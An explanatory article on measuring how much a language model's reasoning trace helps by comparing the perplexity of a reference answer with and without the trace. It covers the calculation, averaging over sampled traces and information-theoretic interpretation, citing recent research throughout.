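# Using the fall in answer perplexity to measure whether a reasoning trace helps a model

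## Reasoning traces, reference answers and perplexity

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When given a hard question, it commonly writes several hundred words of working before it states an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. To test whether the trace helped, a researcher can take problems whose correct answers are already known and compare how probable the model makes each answer with and without the trace after the question. The usual measure is perplexity, which speech-recognition researchers introduced in the 1970s to gauge how hard a text is to predict. Perplexity falls as the correct answer becomes more probable, so a fall counts as a sign that the reasoning helped.

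The length of a trace is a poor guide to its value. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, had the model Qwen2.5-32B solve problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with worked human solutions. The model's solutions averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens (words or fragments of words) depending on the subject, compared with 360 to 780 for the human ones. Solutions that ended in a wrong answer were longer than those that ended in a right one. Hard problems probably cause both the length and the mistakes, so this difference does not show that the extra words did harm. Checking the final answer is more informative, but a correct answer does not show that the model needed its trace, because it might have given the same answer without one.

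### Scoring an answer the model did not write

At each step, a language model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

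To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To score a known answer, the researcher feeds in the answer's tokens instead, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the reference answer, meaning the answer that the dataset supplies as correct, is "Charles Darwin". The researcher looks up the probability of "Charles" after the question, adds "Charles" to the text even if another token was more probable, and then looks up the probability of "Darwin". Multiplying the two gives the probability of the whole answer.

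A single run of the model covers all the tokens of the answer, because the model computes a prediction at every position of its input at once. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing such models, sets out the procedure:

1. Join the question and the answer into one sequence, leaving off the answer's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting.
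2. Run the model once. If the answer has m tokens, the last m positions of the output hold the probabilities for them, in order.
3. Take the logarithm of the probability that each position gives to the actual answer token.
4. Add these logarithms up.

Scoring the answer with a trace works the same way, except that the trace goes between the question and the answer. The model never generates its own answer, so the score for a given trace does not depend on random sampling.

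Scoring a fixed answer is also faster than generating one. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) converted benchmarks that require generated answers into ones that only require scoring fixed answers, cutting evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. The largest reduction was from nearly two hours to less than a minute. Measuring traces achieves only part of that saving, because a model still has to write the trace first.

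The larger obstacle is that many commercial services withhold their models' token probabilities or release only a few of them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, therefore scores open-weight models by log-likelihood and closed models by the text they generate. Researchers can use an open model to score a closed model's traces, but the result then describes how much the trace helps the open model rather than the closed model that wrote it.

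A smaller problem can arise where the prompt joins the answer. Software that splits text into tokens may split the joined text differently from the two parts taken separately, and the model then receives a sequence of a kind it rarely saw in training. A stray space at the end of the prompt can cause this, and the usual fix is to move that space to the start of the answer.

### Nats, cross-entropy and perplexity

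The probability of a long answer is a product of many numbers below one, so it soon becomes too small to work with. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Natural logarithms give values in nats, and flipping the sign makes larger values correspond to more surprising tokens. A token with probability 1 then has a value of 0 nats, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 has 4.6. In the example above, "all" has a value of 0.82 nats and "that" about 2.5.

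The total still grows with the length of the answer, which would make every long answer look improbable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average cost per token, the cross-entropy. (In general, cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution with a true one. Here the true distribution puts all its weight on the token that actually comes next, so only that token's probability matters.) Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. For an answer y of m tokens after a context x:

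cross-entropy = −(1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their negative log probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08 nats. The average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity has no upper limit, and its minimum is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1.

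Perplexity gives the size of an equivalent even choice, which can differ from the number of words that are actually possible. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on this text. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although all three words remain possible at every step.

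Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so the perplexities of two models that split text differently cannot be properly compared. This matters little when studying traces, because the same model scores the same answer twice. A more serious limitation is that perplexity does not account for the probabilities of other answers. The correct answer's probability may rise from 0.01 to 0.2 while a wrong answer's stays at 0.7, and the model would still usually get the question wrong.

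Hangya and colleagues followed eight models through training and compared the log-likelihood of correct answers with the models' ability to generate them. On grade-school arithmetic, the two tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.81. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the correlation was −0.58, so the models tended to get better at producing the right answers while giving them less probability. A more probable correct answer therefore does not always mean a more capable model. These results do not refute the method of comparing perplexity before and after adding a trace, because they compare versions of a model across training, with no trace in the prompt.

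### Perplexity of what?

Much of the confusion in this literature arises because writers use "perplexity" for different pieces of text without saying which one they mean. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 78, and the total is therefore 418. The second product should be 68, and the reference answer is 408.

The perplexity of the trace itself, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model, will probably be low because the trace is ordinary arithmetic prose with one wrong digit.

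Or they might compute the answer perplexity, which measures how hard the reference answer is to predict after the trace. Suppose the model now gives 418 a probability of 0.97, some other number 0.02, and the reference answer, 408, only 0.01. If each number is a single token, the answer perplexity is 100, which means the trace has made the correct answer very hard to predict.

Finally, they might compute the entropy of the model's answer distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across the possible answers, regardless of which one is correct. The calculation takes the negative log probability of each possible answer, in nats, weights it by that answer's probability, and adds up the results. Here the entropy is about 0.15 nats, which is close to certainty. If the model had multiplied correctly and put its 0.97 on 408, the entropy would be the same, but the answer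 perplexity would drop from 100 to 1.03.

Published work uses all of these, sometimes under misleading names. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the perplexity of the reasoning text. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) likewise compares the average perplexity of correct and incorrect chains of thought. *NOVER* (2025), a method for training models without an answer checker, uses the term "reasoning perplexity" for the perplexity of the reference answer given the reasoning, adjusted for the length of the trace.

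Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, use both kinds of measure in one system. To build training examples, they have a model propose several continuations of a line of reasoning and keep the one that gives the whole sequence the lowest perplexity. When they later reward the model, they check whether each reflection step raises the log-probability of a reference response. They describe the low-perplexity continuations as the logically consistent ones, but low perplexity doesn't establish consistency, because a model can also assign high probability to its own habitual mistakes.

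Answer entropy and answer perplexity can give different results. Guo had another model, Qwen3-8B, read the MATH solutions step by step, and tracked the entropy at the answer and the cross-entropy of the reference answer. Entropy fell steadily in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrongly it often stayed flat or rose, at least in the harder subjects. Cross-entropy, which determines answer perplexity, showed no consistent difference between the two groups and was often lower for the wrong solutions.

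This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to use answer perplexity, but I don't think it rules the measure out, because the comparison groups solutions by whether they are right or wrong. The two groups therefore contain different problems with different answers, and some answers are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

### Who wants such a measure

Demand for this measure comes mainly from people who must grade reasoning on tasks that no program can check. A program can check a numerical answer or run a piece of code, but it cannot check whether the next chapter of a novel is correct. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) gave a model a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and had it reason before writing a detailed plan. The reference answer was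 the chapter that the novelist actually wrote. A plan counted as useful if it made that chapter more predictable to a second copy of the model. Before any training, the plans of Qwen 2.5 7B made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average.

The obvious alternative is to have another language model judge the writing, but Jiang and colleagues object that such judges are biased towards text in their own style and by the order in which they see the candidates. Perplexity against a reference avoids both problems and takes little compute. *NOVER* reports that the calculation takes about 5% of total training time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats rewards based on likelihood and perplexity as a separate family. The drawback is that the score depends on one particular reference, so a plan for an excellent chapter may score badly if the novelist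 wrote a different one.

Other researchers want to shorten traces, since every token adds time and expense. Cui and colleagues delete steps from worked examples one at a time, each time choosing the step whose removal leaves perplexity lowest. On one set of linear equations, they cut the worked examples from seven steps to four, and most of the models they tried solved about as many problems as before, though LLaMA3-8B, one of the smaller ones, did worse. They measure the perplexity of the generated reasoning and so don't use a reference answer, but they too want to find out which steps a model can do without. Similarly, when a model writes many solutions to one problem, Guo suggests dropping those whose answer entropy does not fall.

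Safety researchers have a different reason to care. If people are to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, that reasoning needs to be connected to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model for correct final answers does not ensure that its visible reasoning matters to those answers. A trace that contributes nothing should leave the answer's probability unchanged, so a fall in perplexity shows that the trace can make the correct answer more predictable to the model doing the scoring. It does not show whether the model that wrote the trace relied on it. Testing that requires removing or altering the trace and checking whether the model's own answer changes.

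## How the measure is calculated

There are several ways to compare the reference answer's scores with and without a trace, and the choice can determine which traces or models rank higher.

For a question x, a trace t and a reference answer y of m tokens, the procedure is:

1. Have a model respond to x. Remove its final answer and keep the trace t.
2. Put y where the model's own answer stood. Run the scoring model, meaning the model that supplies the probabilities, once over the whole text, and add up the log probabilities of the tokens of y. The sum is log p(y | x, t).
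3. Run the scoring model over x and y without the trace, and add up the log probabilities of the same tokens. The sum is log p(y | x).
4. Subtract one sum from the other, or convert both to perplexities and compare those.

Researchers differ over how much of the response to keep. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains models on the probability of the reference answer, replaces the final answer with the reference and keeps everything else. Gurung and Lapata keep only the detailed plan at the end of the reasoning, so their score measures the value of the plan. When Jiang and colleagues rank whole responses, they keep the model's own response and score the reference after it, so a good response can score well even if it follows a poor trace.

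Step 3 needs only one run per question because its result does not depend on the trace. Gurung and Lapata compute it for their whole dataset before training begins. They also let the prompt's wording differ between the two conditions, since an instruction to follow a plan makes no sense without one. The score therefore includes any effect of the changed wording.

### A four-token answer

Suppose the reference answer has four tokens, and the scoring model gives them these probabilities:

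| Answer token | Without the trace | With the trace | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.036 | 0.650 | 2.89 |

The bottom row shows the product of the probabilities and the sum of the gains. Without the trace, the log probability of the answer is −3.32 nats. The average negative log probability is 0.83 nats per token, and its exponential is the perplexity, 2.30. With the trace, the log probability is −0.43 nats, the average negative log probability is 0.11 nats per token, and the perplexity is 1.11.

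Almost three quarters of the gain comes from the first token. Under teacher forcing, the model has the correct first token in its input when it predicts the second, so the later tokens were already fairly easy to predict without the trace.

### Four forms and how they relate

Write P₀ for the answer perplexity without the trace and P₁ for the perplexity with it. The comparison then has four common forms:

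raw difference = P₀ − P₁

perplexity ratio = P₀ / P₁

percent improvement = 100 × (P₀ − P₁) / P₀

log-probability gain = log p(y | x, t) − log p(y | x)

Gurung and Lapata use the percent form in their work on story writing. The value is positive when the trace made the reference answer easier to predict and negative when it made the answer harder to predict. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use the log-probability gain in *RLP*, a method that rewards a model for thinking before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. The gain is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a gain of 2.89 nats means the trace made the whole answer about 18 times (e^2.89) as probable.

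Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost per token, so a few lines of algebra connect the forms. Let G be the log-probability gain and g = G/m the gain per token. Then:

P₀ / P₁ = exp(g)

percent improvement = 100 × (1 − exp(−g))

raw difference = P₀ × (1 − exp(−g))

The ratio and the percent improvement depend on g alone, and both rise when g rises. They therefore always put two cases in the same order. The raw difference also depends on P₀, so it can put them in a different order. Compare a trace that lowers perplexity from 100 to 60 with one that lowers it from 3 to 1.2:

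| Form | Four-token example | From 100 to 60 | From 3 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 1.18 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity ratio | 2.06 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Percent improvement | 51.5% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per token, in nats | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The fall from 100 to 60 is more than twenty times as large as the other fall when measured by raw difference, but smaller by every other form of the measure. The raw difference mostly reflects how hard the answer was to predict without the trace, so it is a poor way to compare traces across questions.

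Perplexity cannot go below 1, so the percent improvement cannot exceed 100 × (1 − 1/P₀), where P₀ is the answer's perplexity before any reasoning. An answer with a P₀ of 1.1 can improve by at most 9%, however good the trace is. In the four-token example, the maximum is 56.4% and the actual improvement was 51.5%. Every trace therefore scores low on an easy question, so a low score alone does not show that the reasoning was poor.

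All four forms produce the same ranking when the traces belong to one question and one model scores them, because P₀ and m are then the same for every trace. P₁ by itself also produces this ranking, so *NOVER*, which ranks a group of responses to the same prompt, leaves out the no-trace score.

*REFACT* (2026), a method for producing compact traces that restate facts from a source text, also reports only the perplexity of the reference answer after each method's traces. Its traces gave the lowest perplexity on two question-answering datasets. This comparison is sound if the same model scores all the traces. If each method uses its own trained model as the scorer, a lower perplexity may only mean that this model already gave the answers a lower perplexity before it read any trace. Perplexity after the trace also doesn't show whether any of the methods did better than no trace at all.

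### Long and short answers

Unlike the gain per token, the total gain G grows with the length of the answer. Gurung and Lapata gave their top reward to any plan that lowered perplexity by at least 2%, while the fall in the four-token example was 51.5%. A 2% fall is about 0.02 nats per token, which adds up to 61 nats over a chapter of 3,000 tokens. This makes the exact text of the chapter about 10²⁶ times more probable, compared with 18 times for the short answer.

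Both figures are correct. The total measures how much more likely the model has become to produce the whole answer, and the average measures how much easier each token has become to predict, on average. The average is therefore better suited to comparing answers of different lengths.

One weakness of averaging is that filler in the reference answer dilutes the result. Suppose the dataset adds six tokens of stock phrasing to the four-token answer, and the model predicts them with certainty both with and without the trace. The total gain stays at 2.89 nats, but the gain per token drops from 0.72 to 0.29 and the percent improvement from 51.5% to 25.1%. Two datasets with the same questions can therefore give different percentages if the reference answer is "12" in one and "The final answer is 12" in the other.

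Yu and colleagues object to the usual average for another reason. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a single very small probability strongly affects that mean. They compare an answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one whose tokens have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The perplexities are 5.4 and 3.2, though only the first token's probability differs slightly, and that token might just be an unexpected synonym. They therefore use the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.537 and 0.550. They then subtract the mean calculated without the trace from the mean calculated with it, and set negative results to zero.

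The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is steadier, but it can hide a low probability on the token that matters. If an answer has three stock tokens at 0.99 and a number at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.745, even though the model has practically ruled out the correct number. The perplexity is 3.2, compared with 1.01 if the number also had 0.99. Setting negative results to zero also loses information, because a seriously harmful trace then gets the same score as one with no effect. Both choices may suit training, where a few extreme values can upset the process, but they discard too much information for measuring a trace's effect.

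*NOVER* adjusts for the length of the trace as well as the length of the answer. It divides the average negative log-probability per answer token by 1 + log(k), where k is the number of tokens in the trace, before taking the exponential. With natural logarithms and a trace of 400 tokens, the divisor is about 7, and an ordinary perplexity of 10.8 becomes 1.41. Published values of this "reasoning perplexity" are therefore far lower than ordinary answer perplexities, and the two are not comparable. The adjustment also favours long traces. If the ordinary perplexity is 4 in both cases, a trace of 100 tokens scores 1.28 and a trace of 1,000 tokens scores 1.19, which is better. This would be a serious fault in a before-and-after comparison, because the adjustment would make even an irrelevant trace seem to help.

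### Averaging over a dataset

Perplexities vary enormously between questions, so the few hardest questions dominate an arithmetic mean. Suppose that traces change the perplexity on three questions from 2 to 1.5, from 4 to 2, and from 1,000 to 1,100. The arithmetic mean rises from 335 to 368, which suggests that the traces did harm. The geometric mean falls from 20 to 14.9, an improvement of about 26%, because it gives equal weight to equal proportional changes and two of the three traces helped substantially.

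Averaging logarithms and taking the exponential at the end produces this geometric mean. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity this way. Logarithms also have the theoretical advantage of tying the measure to cross-entropy, which language models minimise in their basic training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the log-probability gain, averaged over the tokens that really follow a given text, equals the fall in cross-entropy. The proof simply splits the average of a difference into a difference of averages.

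Percentages do not average as well as gains per token. If one trace halves perplexity (+50%) and another doubles it (−100%), the mean is −25%, even though their gains of +0.69 and −0.69 nats per token cancel. It is safer to average the gains and then convert the mean to a percentage.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to weight the questions in the average. A per-answer average computes the mean log probability per token within each answer and then gives every answer equal weight, while a per-token average pools all the answer tokens in the dataset. Suppose traces raise the log probability of a two-token answer by 3 nats and lower that of a 98-token answer by 4.9 nats. The per-answer average is a gain of 0.73 nats per token, but the per-token average is a loss of 0.02 because the long answer supplies nearly all the tokens. The choice of weighting could therefore reverse the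 conclusion in a dataset that mixes numerical answers with written proofs.

### One trace or reasoning in general

The calculation so far gives the value of one trace. A model given the same question again will usually write a different trace, which may help more, help less or mislead. To measure the value of reasoning in general, a researcher has to sample many traces and average their values.

There are two ways to average over several traces, and they give different results. One averages the reference answer's log probabilities given each trace. The other averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Only the second describes how often the model would produce the reference answer, because when the model samples a trace and then answers, its chance of producing that answer is the average of the probabilities.

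Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two traces. The reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after the good trace and 0.001 after the bad one.

average of the logs = (log 0.9 + log 0.001) / 2 = (−0.11 − 6.91) / 2 = −3.51

log of the average = log((0.9 + 0.001) / 2) = log 0.4505 = −0.80

An average log probability of −3.51 corresponds to a probability of 0.03, yet the model would give the reference answer 45% of the time. The logarithm flattens as its input grows, so a fall from 0.45 to 0.001 lowers it far more than a rise from 0.45 to 0.9 raises it. Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curved functions, guarantees that the average of the logs never exceeds the log of the average, so any error is an underestimate.

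The error can change whether reasoning appears to help. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 without a trace, the average log-probability gain is −1.90 nats, and reasoning appears to do harm. Averaging the probabilities before taking the log gives a gain of 0.81 nats. Averaging the logs biases the comparison against reasoning because the no-trace score needs no sampling and so doesn't have this error.

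Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, where they introduce the training method JEPO, give an exact expression for the gap. They treat the trace as a hidden variable that lies between the question and the answer. The gap is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between two distributions over traces:

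log p̄(y | x) − average of log p(y | x, t) = KL( p(t | x) ‖ p(t | x, y) )

Here p̄(y | x) is the probability of the reference answer averaged over traces. The distribution of traces that the model writes is p(t | x), and p(t | x, y) is their distribution given the correct answer. In the example, the model writes the two traces equally often, but given the correct answer, the good trace has a probability of 0.999. The divergence between these distributions is 2.71 nats, which equals the difference between −3.51 and −0.80. This difference is zero only if the answer has the same probability after every trace.

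The average of the logs is still useful where a confident mistake would do serious harm, because one very bad trace lowers it sharply. It measures the gain from a typical trace, while the log of the average measures the gain from letting the model reason. A report should state which figure it gives.

### How many traces, and at what cost

Nobody can average over every trace a model might write, so researchers sample n of them and compute:

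log( (1/n) × [p(y | x, t₁) + … + p(y | x, tₙ)] )

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced this kind of estimate for neural networks that learn hidden descriptions of data. With one trace, it is on average just the average of the logs. They proved that additional samples never make the expected estimate worse and that, under mild conditions, it approaches the true value as n grows. For the two-trace model above, the expected estimate improves as follows:

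| Traces sampled | Expected estimate | Shortfall in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.51 | 2.71 |
| 2 | −2.15 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −1.21 | 0.41 |
| 8 | −0.89 | 0.09 |
| 32 | −0.81 | 0.02 |

An approximation in *Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator* (2020) leads to the rule of thumb that, for large enough n, the shortfall is about s²/(2n), where s is the standard deviation of the answer's probability across traces divided by its mean. In the example, s² is close to 1, so ten traces should reduce the shortfall to roughly 0.05 nats. Hard questions need many more traces. If only one trace in a hundred raises the answer's probability to 0.9 and the rest leave it at 0.001, s² is about 80, and the same accuracy requires about 800 traces.

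Published work uses far fewer traces. Tang and colleagues compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 traces in training and used four to estimate likelihood on test questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used one trace for routine monitoring and 32 for a less frequent, more careful estimate. They trained one version of Llama 3.2 3B on the probability of the reference answer. On MATH, the log probability it gave that answer averaged −1.97 nats per token with one trace and −1.32 with 32, or perplexities of about 7.2 and 3.7. For a version trained on the log probability, the figures were −0.79 and −0.68 nats. Training on log probability heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which presumably makes the answer's probability vary less between traces and so narrows the gap.

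In one comparison, the result depends on the number of traces. A version of the same model trained on the average token probability scored −1.08 with one trace, worse than the −0.97 of a version trained to answer without a trace. With 32 traces, it scored −0.77, better than the no-trace version. The same reversal occurred on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems, for both Llama and Qwen models. One trace per question is therefore too few to determine whether reasoning helps, even with thousands of questions, because averaging over more questions does not remove an error that is always in the same direction. Comparisons between methods also need the same number of traces per question for each method.

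The estimate is rarely far above the true value. Burda and colleagues show that the chance of overshooting by b nats or more is at most e^−b, which is 5% for three nats. Some methods correct the shortfall without more samples, but they lose this guarantee. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) describes one of them, Nowozin's jackknife. It multiplies the estimate from all n traces by n, then subtracts n − 1 times the average of the estimates that leave out one trace each. This often reduces the error, but the result can be too high. For the two-trace model with n = 4, the expected result is −0.27, which overshoots the true −0.80 by more than the uncorrected estimate falls short.

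The probabilities of long answers are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the software subtracts the largest log probability from all of them before taking exponentials and adds it back at the end. For two traces with log probabilities of −800 and −803, the logarithm of the average probability is then −800.64. Tang and colleagues warn against dividing each log probability by the answer's length before averaging over traces. A per-token figure should instead be calculated by dividing the logarithm of the average by the answer's length. If the answer in the earlier two-trace example had four tokens, dividing first would give −0.55 nats per token instead of the correct −0.20.

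With long answers, the best trace also tends to dominate the estimate. Over thousands of tokens, the log probabilities from different traces can easily differ by tens of nats, and the estimate is then roughly the highest log probability minus log n. For 32 traces, log n is 3.5 nats, which hardly matters per token in a 3,000-token chapter. But the estimate then describes the best of the 32 traces much more than the typical one.

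Generating the traces takes most of the compute. For 500 questions with 32 traces of 1,500 tokens each, a model has to generate 24 million tokens. Scoring takes 16,000 further runs with a trace and 500 without, and each run processes its whole text at once. In *NOVER*, too, sampling responses took most of the training time. Compute rises in proportion to the number of traces, so going from 4 to 32 multiplies it by eight. A researcher who has already sampled many responses per question to measure accuracy can reuse the traces from those responses and run only the scoring.

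## What a fall in perplexity says about information

Researchers often describe the fall in perplexity as the amount of information that a trace provides about the answer. Guo defines the usefulness of reasoning this way, and *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), which compares how models think in different subjects, calls the average fall in the correct answer's perplexity from one reasoning step to the next "information gain". But in the exact sense defined by Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a trace that a model writes for itself normally adds no information. The later theory of usable information fits the measure better.

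### Mutual information

Take the question 347 × 286, whose answer is 99,242. Suppose a model gives that answer a probability of 0.001 straight after the question, and 0.9 after a trace that works through the multiplication. The log-probability gain is log(0.9 / 0.001), or 6.8 nats. It has the same form as a standard quantity in information theory:

pointwise mutual information = log( r(y | x, t) / r(y | x) )

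Here r(y | x) is the true probability of the reference answer y given the question x, and r(y | x, t) is its true probability given the trace t as well. "True" means that these probabilities match how often questions, traces and reference answers really occur together. Averaging over all such cases gives the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; T | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, T)

The capital letters stand for the answer, trace and question, which vary from case to case, and H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The conditional mutual information, which cannot be negative, is therefore the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question and the true probabilities.

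The log-probability gain puts the scoring model's probabilities in place of the true ones. A model's cross-entropy equals the true entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, an identity that Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, use to analyse how models learn from reasoning. Writing it out with and without the trace, and subtracting, gives:

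average log-probability gain = I(Y; T | X) + D₀ − D₁

D₀ and D₁ are the average divergences of the model's predictions from the best possible ones, without and with the trace respectively. The average gain equals the conditional mutual information if the two divergences are equal, as they are when the model predicts perfectly in both conditions. Otherwise the gain also includes the change in the model's error.

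### Why a model's own trace adds no Shannon information

When a model writes a trace from the question alone, the trace depends on the question, the model's fixed weights and the random draws used in sampling. The reference answer influences none of these, so given the question, knowing the answer does not help predict the trace. Statistical independence is symmetric, so seeing the trace cannot change the true probability of the answer either. The ratio inside the pointwise mutual information is therefore 1 for every trace, and its logarithm and the average are both zero.

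This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing evidence cannot increase the information it holds about something else. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, notes that the theorem needs only this kind of conditional independence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and concludes that a model's output cannot hold more information about the correct answer than its input.

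In a teaching example from *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026), a pupil says that (−2)² is −4. The pupil may have squared 2 and then attached the minus sign, or multiplied −2 by 2. A language model can reason at length about which mistake it was, but Xu and Yu prove that its reasoning holds no information about the pupil beyond what is in the original question and answer, provided the model knows nothing else about the pupil. Asking the pupil for (−3)² could settle the matter, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6.

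In the multiplication problem, the question fully determines the answer. An ideal predictor gives 99,242 a probability of 1 before reading any trace, so no trace can raise it.

The premise most likely to fail in practice is that the trace depends only on the question. A model that searches the web while reasoning may bring in outside facts. A calculator adds none, because its result already follows from the question. Memorised answers do not count as outside information if the same model writes and scores the trace, because it has the same memory with and without the trace. If another model does the scoring, the trace may contain facts that the scorer never learned.

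When the premise holds, I(Y; T | X) is zero and the average gain equals D₀ − D₁, the fall in the scoring model's error. A positive average gain then shows that the model was not fully using the question.

The same conclusion holds, without reference to true probabilities, when a model scores its own traces. Suppose the probability the model assigns to the reference answer without a trace equaled the average of the probabilities it assigns after each trace it might write. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-probability gain would then be zero or negative. A positive average gain therefore means that the model assigns the reference answer less probability when answering directly than it assigns on average after reasoning.

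For multiplication, the obvious explanation is limited computation. A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which may be too few to multiply two three-digit numbers. A trace splits the work into stages and keeps the intermediate results where the model can read them.

Other failings in a model can also produce a positive average. *Why think step by step?* (2023) addresses the same puzzle of why reasoning improves conclusions when it supplies no new data from the world. It suggests that training data mostly show closely related things together, so a model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris has an oceanic climate even if no training text mentions France's capital and that climate together. Stating the first fact lets the model use the second. In this case the model lacks suitable training examples more than computation, although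 unlimited computation would let it connect the two facts without writing anything down.

### When the writer has seen the answer

A trace does add real information if the question leaves the answer open and the writer of the trace has seen the reference. Suppose a smudge hides the last digit of 286, and every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. An ideal predictor that sees only the smudged question can compute the ten possible products, but it can't determine which one is the reference answer, so it gives each a probability of 0.1. Someone who has seen the answer, 99,242, can write in the trace that the missing digit is 6, which gives even an ideal predictor log 10, or 2.3 nats, of information.

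A limited scoring model can gain from either trace. If it first gives each of the ten products a probability of 0.001, and the list raises each to 0.1, the gain is 4.6 nats, all from saved work. A trace that names the missing digit and works out the product, 99,242, might raise that product's probability from 0.001 to 1. This gain is 6.9 nats, of which 2.3 are Shannon information and 4.6 are saved work. The measure gives only the total, so a researcher has to know how the trace was produced to separate the two.

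The distinction matters most for open-ended tasks. The story so far does not determine a novel's next chapter, so a plan by someone who has read that chapter could add a lot of information. In Gurung and Lapata's work on stories, the model plans without seeing the chapter. However, training can still put information about the reference chapters into the weights of the model that writes the plans, while the model that scores them stays unchanged. A fair test therefore needs chapters outside the training data.

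People who write worked solutions to mathematics problems usually know the answer when they start. If the problem has only one correct answer, their solutions add no Shannon information, but they can lead a limited scorer to the answer sooner. Guo found that the scoring model's uncertainty dropped sharply in the first few steps of human solutions and then levelled off, while it fell gradually in correct solutions written by other models. Guo attributes the difference to human strategy, since people narrow down the possible answers early. Hindsight may also contribute, because an author who has already solved the problem can leave out the false starts. Some scores for written explanations try to allow for a writer who knew the answer. One, REV, counts only what an explanation adds beyond the input and the answer label, according to *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023).

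### The reference answer and the model's own answer

The claim that traces provide information often depends on conflating the answer in the dataset with the answer the model gives. A trace normally contains Shannon information about the model's own answer, since the model reads the trace before answering.

Suppose half of a model's traces for 347 × 286 are correct and half contain an error that leads to 98,242. After a correct trace, the model gives 99,242 a probability of 0.9 and 98,242 a probability of 0.1. After a faulty trace, these probabilities are reversed, and without a trace they are 0.5 each. The mutual information between the trace and the model's own answer is 0.37 nats, but the average log-probability gain for the reference answer is −0.51 nats.

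Every trace in this example makes the model more certain, but on average the traces lower the log probability of the correct answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a model can become less uncertain without getting closer to the truth. They also tested sixteen open-weight models on four sets of reasoning problems. In models with only basic training, a fall in uncertainty was not a reliable sign that the correct answer had become more probable. It was generally a more reliable sign after further training on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning.

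Guo defines the usefulness of a trace as its conditional mutual information with the correct answer, but estimates it from the entropy of the scoring model's predictions. These are different quantities. Under the true probabilities, the conditional mutual information is zero for a trace written from the question alone.

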